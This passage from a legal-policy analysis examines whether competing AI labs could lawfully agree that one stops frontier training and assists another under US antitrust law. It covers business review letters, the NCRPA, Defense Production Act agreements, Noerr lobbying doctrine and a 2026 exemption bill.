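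Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask whether it would sue to stop them, a procedure called business review. The division can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, answer that it probably would, or decline to say. It considers only future conduct, so the labs would have to ask before Lab B stopped. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

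A favourable letter is only a statement of what the division intends, and the division can change its mind. According to its rules, however, it has never brought criminal charges against a company that disclosed everything when requesting a letter. The FTC, the states and private plaintiffs can still sue, and customers could claim triple damages. The letter would therefore protect Lab B's executives from prison more than it would protect the company from financial loss.

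Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that these reviews often take months. The department can work faster, though. In 2020 it promised to answer requests about the coronavirus pandemic within seven days, and that April it told a group of medical suppliers that it would not challenge their plan to get protective equipment to hospitals sooner. But those suppliers were cooperating to increase supply, while Lab B would be asking to reduce it. The department might well approve a joint safety test, but it is much less likely to approve Lab B's departure, since it prosecutes companies in other industries for agreeing to limit output.

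### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued jointly by the FTC and the Justice Department. Under these guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a joint research project if at least three other independent companies could do comparable research. Labs C, D and E would have met that minimum, but the test did not apply to agreements that are illegal per se.

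The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said this "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Berger, a lawyer at Steptoe. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked, among other things, whether companies needed more guidance on joint licensing, data sharing and conditional dealing with competitors.

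The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety, and the agencies do not appear to have issued any by early December.

New guidelines could help with the milder forms of assistance. In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead also asks them to explain when a coordinated pause might qualify for that treatment. But guidelines would not stop a customer or a state from suing, and a court could disagree with them.

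Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed a law to protect them in December 2015, 20 months later. Just Security describes that as quick. A similar delay would use up most of the two years the Assist Clause gives as an example.

### Registering a joint research project

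The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research firmer protection. Congress passed the original version in 1984, when it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from pooling their research. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues over the conduct they disclosed can recover only actual damages, with interest and legal costs. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve the project, and it also applies to claims under similar state laws.

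If subscribers lost $1.2 billion, as in the earlier example, the notice could limit their recovery to $1.2 billion plus interest and costs, instead of $3.6 billion.

Just Security argues that the Act seldom suits AI labs, because researchers who discover a danger need to call each other immediately, without negotiating a contract first. That objection is fair for emergencies, but Labs A and B would be signing a contract anyway.

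The Act does not generally protect an agreement that restricts a member's research outside the venture, but it makes an exception for restrictions reasonably required to stop a member from misusing the venture's secrets. Lab B's halt might qualify while its researchers had access to Lab A's unreleased model, if a court agreed that confidentiality agreements would not be enough to prevent misuse. Neither an open-ended promise to stand down nor an agreement to divide up customers would qualify.

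The labs might prefer to work through a standards body. Since 2004 the Act has given such bodies similar protection, but not the companies that take part in them. A body that wrote a rule about when labs must stop training would be better protected than the labs that agreed to follow it.

### An agreement the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president, or an official acting for the president, to invite competing companies to make a "voluntary agreement" if conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials supervise the companies' meetings and keep records of them.

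Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits, including those brought by customers or under similar state laws. They can lose this defence if they go beyond the agreement's terms, or if a plaintiff shows that they acted to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

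A government-sponsored agreement is probably the strongest protection that existing law offers Labs A and B. A government that feared losing control of AI could sponsor one under which Lab B lent Lab A its chips and safety researchers. It could also try to include a pause, but governments have mostly used this power to get more of something. The attorney general would have to explain why a pause by one lab helps national defence when a foreign lab might keep training. The labs cannot start the process themselves, and an agreement lasts at most five years unless the government renews it.

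### A law that requires the halt

If Congress ordered labs to stop training at a specified level of capability, they would not need an agreement with each other to stop. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors, but sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. A law would also help Lab B's directors, who would not have to justify the lost earnings to stockholders because further training would be illegal.

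The law would have to command what the labs promised to do. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials knew of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting permission and they had not followed it. Similarly, the White House has endorsed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence, but an endorsement of that kind would not protect an agreement to stop training.

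A state could also require a halt. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943) and later decisions, federal antitrust law does not prevent a state from replacing competition with regulation, as long as the state makes that intention clear and actively supervises any private companies involved. California could order labs to pause when their models fail a state test, but it could not simply authorise Labs A and B to decide between themselves which should stop.

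A legislature is unlikely to write a rule that stops only the lab in second place. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider duty to pace frontier development. Under such a law, Lab A would have to slow down too. That would serve the Assist Clause's purpose quite well by giving the leading lab time for testing, but Lab B would neither stand down nor assist anyone.

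### Asking for a law before it exists

The labs may campaign together for a law that would make all of them stop, even if they hope to profit from it. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors in trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation, whatever their motive. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended this protection to lobbying the executive branch. Labs A to E could therefore share a draft bill and visit the White House together.

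The labs could not start the halt together while they waited for an answer. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city soon gave in. The FTC sued, and in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had broken antitrust law. They were free to lobby for higher fees, but *Noerr* did not protect their boycott, because they limited competition themselves to get those fees. In *Noerr*, any limit would have come from the laws the railways wanted. The Court applied the per se rule even though higher fees might have given poor defendants better lawyers.

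Suppose the five labs agree to stop training in June to press Congress for a law requiring them to stop, and Congress passes it in December. They could still be liable for the six months before it passed. Each lab could have paused independently in June without that risk. If they did make a private agreement, a plaintiff might use their lobbying as evidence of the agreement's purpose.

The protection also depends on whom they lobby. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Although many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, the Supreme Court refused immunity because the association was private and its members had economic interests in the outcome. Labs would take a similar risk if they set halt rules through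 an industry body, hoping that governments would copy them.

### The exemption bill

The closest thing to a statutory waiver is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which one senator and one representative from each party introduced on 23 July. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) presented it mainly as a response to foreign "distillation" (training a model on a competitor's outputs to copy its abilities), but the text covers much of what Lab B promised.

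The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce certain AI security risks. It defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel, which covers model weights, chips and researchers. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the "development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, as well as its release and use. Before starting a delay, they would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, so Labs A and B could in theory halt the day after filing.

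The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Self-improving AI is also covered if it creates a substantial risk of one of these. General anxiety about a race would not be enough, but Labs A and B could probably describe a listed risk if Lab A's next model were nearly able to design its own successor.

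The labs would find it harder to satisfy the bill's requirement that they act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such risks, with no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct serving another purpose. A $10 billion payment to Lab B would be difficult to explain, and so would Lab B's best business reason for stopping, which is that it expected to lose the race and wanted to save the money. The evidence that best protects Lab B's directors under ordinary Delaware law would therefore weaken its claim to the exemption. As a PBC, Lab B could more easily give both courts the same reason for stopping.

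Lab A would also have to use any assistance for security and adopt controls that limit other uses, so the bill would protect help with making AGI safe much better than help with building it. Lab A could test models on Lab B's chips, but it would lose the exemption if it used the chips to train its next commercial product.

The bill's permission to share information and assistance does not allow market allocation, but the sentence setting that limit does not mention the separate permission for delays, and this gap could matter a great deal. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists market allocation among the things that stay illegal, without distinguishing between the two permissions. A plaintiff would argue that Lab B had left the market to Lab A, the labs would answer that they had merely limited training, and a court would have to decide which description fits.

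The exemption would be a defence that the labs must prove after someone sues. A customer might therefore still obtain the labs' internal emails and put the labs through a long case. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example because Lab B's halt would let a Chinese lab catch up.

Congress appears not to have passed this bill or any other exemption for AI labs by early December 2026, though the idea has had some support there. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a June amendment containing a similar exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill.

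### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay started a public argument about the proposal. According to Stan, Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies and grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, but he may have been referring only to safety testing.

Neither asked for permission to stand down. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A waiver granting everything Amodei requested might still not cover Lab B's promise.

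Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration criticized as an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But another senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

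This hostility affects more than the waiver, because the same administration would have to issue a business review letter or sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act. Labs A and B could still register a research project without its approval, but that would give the halt only limited protection.

Opponents outside the government mostly argue that an exemption would entrench the current leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. He prefers government enforcement and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing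 of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse". The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had already accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" over his calls for regulation, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

An Anthropic representative answered this kind of charge in a post on X, preserved by The Code/X Archive. The representative argued that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that its preferred version of pacing would restrain the very best models while leaving others free to catch up.

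That reply is reasonable for a speed limit, but it doesn't work for a stand-down. A limit on the best models narrows Lab A's lead, whereas Lab B's withdrawal removes Lab A's closest competitor, and Lab B's assistance widens the lead further. Opponents therefore have a stronger case against exempting Lab B's promise than against the exemption Amodei requested. A lawmaker who wanted to allow a stand-down could reduce the problem by requiring Lab A to accept outside supervision and a limit on its own pace in return.

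Supporters of the bill instead argue that its conditions would prevent abuse. An article in Just Security cites the burden of proof, the notice to the Justice Department and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, and adds that smaller developers could also use the exemption. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the article, so it is not neutral. An industry association quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) likewise says the bill keeps strong antitrust protections.

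Their best evidence that labs need an exemption is testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This shows that the labs' lawyers are worried, but not that the law forbids such talks. Just Security itself presumes that some sharing of this information is already legal. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

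On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow AI but thought guidance would be useful. Only one clearly seemed open to an exemption. Some recommended business review letters, one suggested leaving safety to a standards body, and another preferred direct regulation of AI.

One expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That is also a drawback for Lab B, because a lab that promises to stand down several years from now needs protection that will still exist when the promise comes due. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in 2024, which shows how quickly such protection can disappear.

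### Designs that need no new law

Without government protection, Labs A and B can still choose among several private designs. The comparison below assumes that Lab B is a PBC and has no secret understanding with Lab A.

| Design | Remaining competition-law risk | Corporate approval | How much of the purpose survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted unilateral halt | Low, if Lab B relies on public evidence and tells everyone at once | The board | Lab A loses its closest pursuer but gets no help |
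| Safety help only | Low to moderate, if the labs do not discuss prices, launch dates or limits on output | Management, or the board for large commitments | Lab A gets help, but Lab B keeps racing |
| Publication to all | Very low | Management for safety research, the board for model weights | Lab A gets help, but so does everyone else |
| Non-exclusive licensing | Moderate, and much higher with a promise to halt or a transfer of the research team | The board, and probably no stockholder vote | Lab A gets valuable technology, but Lab B can keep racing |
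| Notified merger | High before approval, because a court may block it, and lower afterwards | The board and holders of a majority of the shares | Nearly all of it, if regulators approve in time |

Publishing safety research is the easiest choice to defend, but it would hardly count as standing down. For a lab worried about a reckless race, publishing the weights of its best model is probably worse than doing nothing, since the other labs trying to catch up with Lab A could use them too.

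Non-exclusive licensing is more likely to be lawful if Lab B offers the same terms to every lab that meets a published safety standard. Lab A would then have no special claim, and a plaintiff would struggle to describe the licence as a reward for letting Lab A win. However, the open offer would weaken the promise, because Lab C might also qualify and use the technology to try to catch up with Lab A.

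Lab B can keep more of the promise by combining a unilateral halt with safety help, provided the halt comes first and does not depend on the help. Suppose Lab B announces in January that it will train no frontier models for a year, and bases its reasons on public evidence. In April it offers to test Lab A's models under a contract that leaves Lab B free to resume training at any time. The labs register the project within 90 days, and could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they begin. A plaintiff would then need evidence that the labs had agreed on the April contract before the January announcement.

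This arrangement would fulfil a modest reading of both halves of the Assist Clause. Lab A would have one fewer competitor for a year and some expert help with safety. But it could not count on Lab B to stay out, because a binding promise would bring back the legal risk the arrangement was meant to avoid. Lab B could start training again in May even if Lab A had slowed its testing schedule in reliance on the halt.
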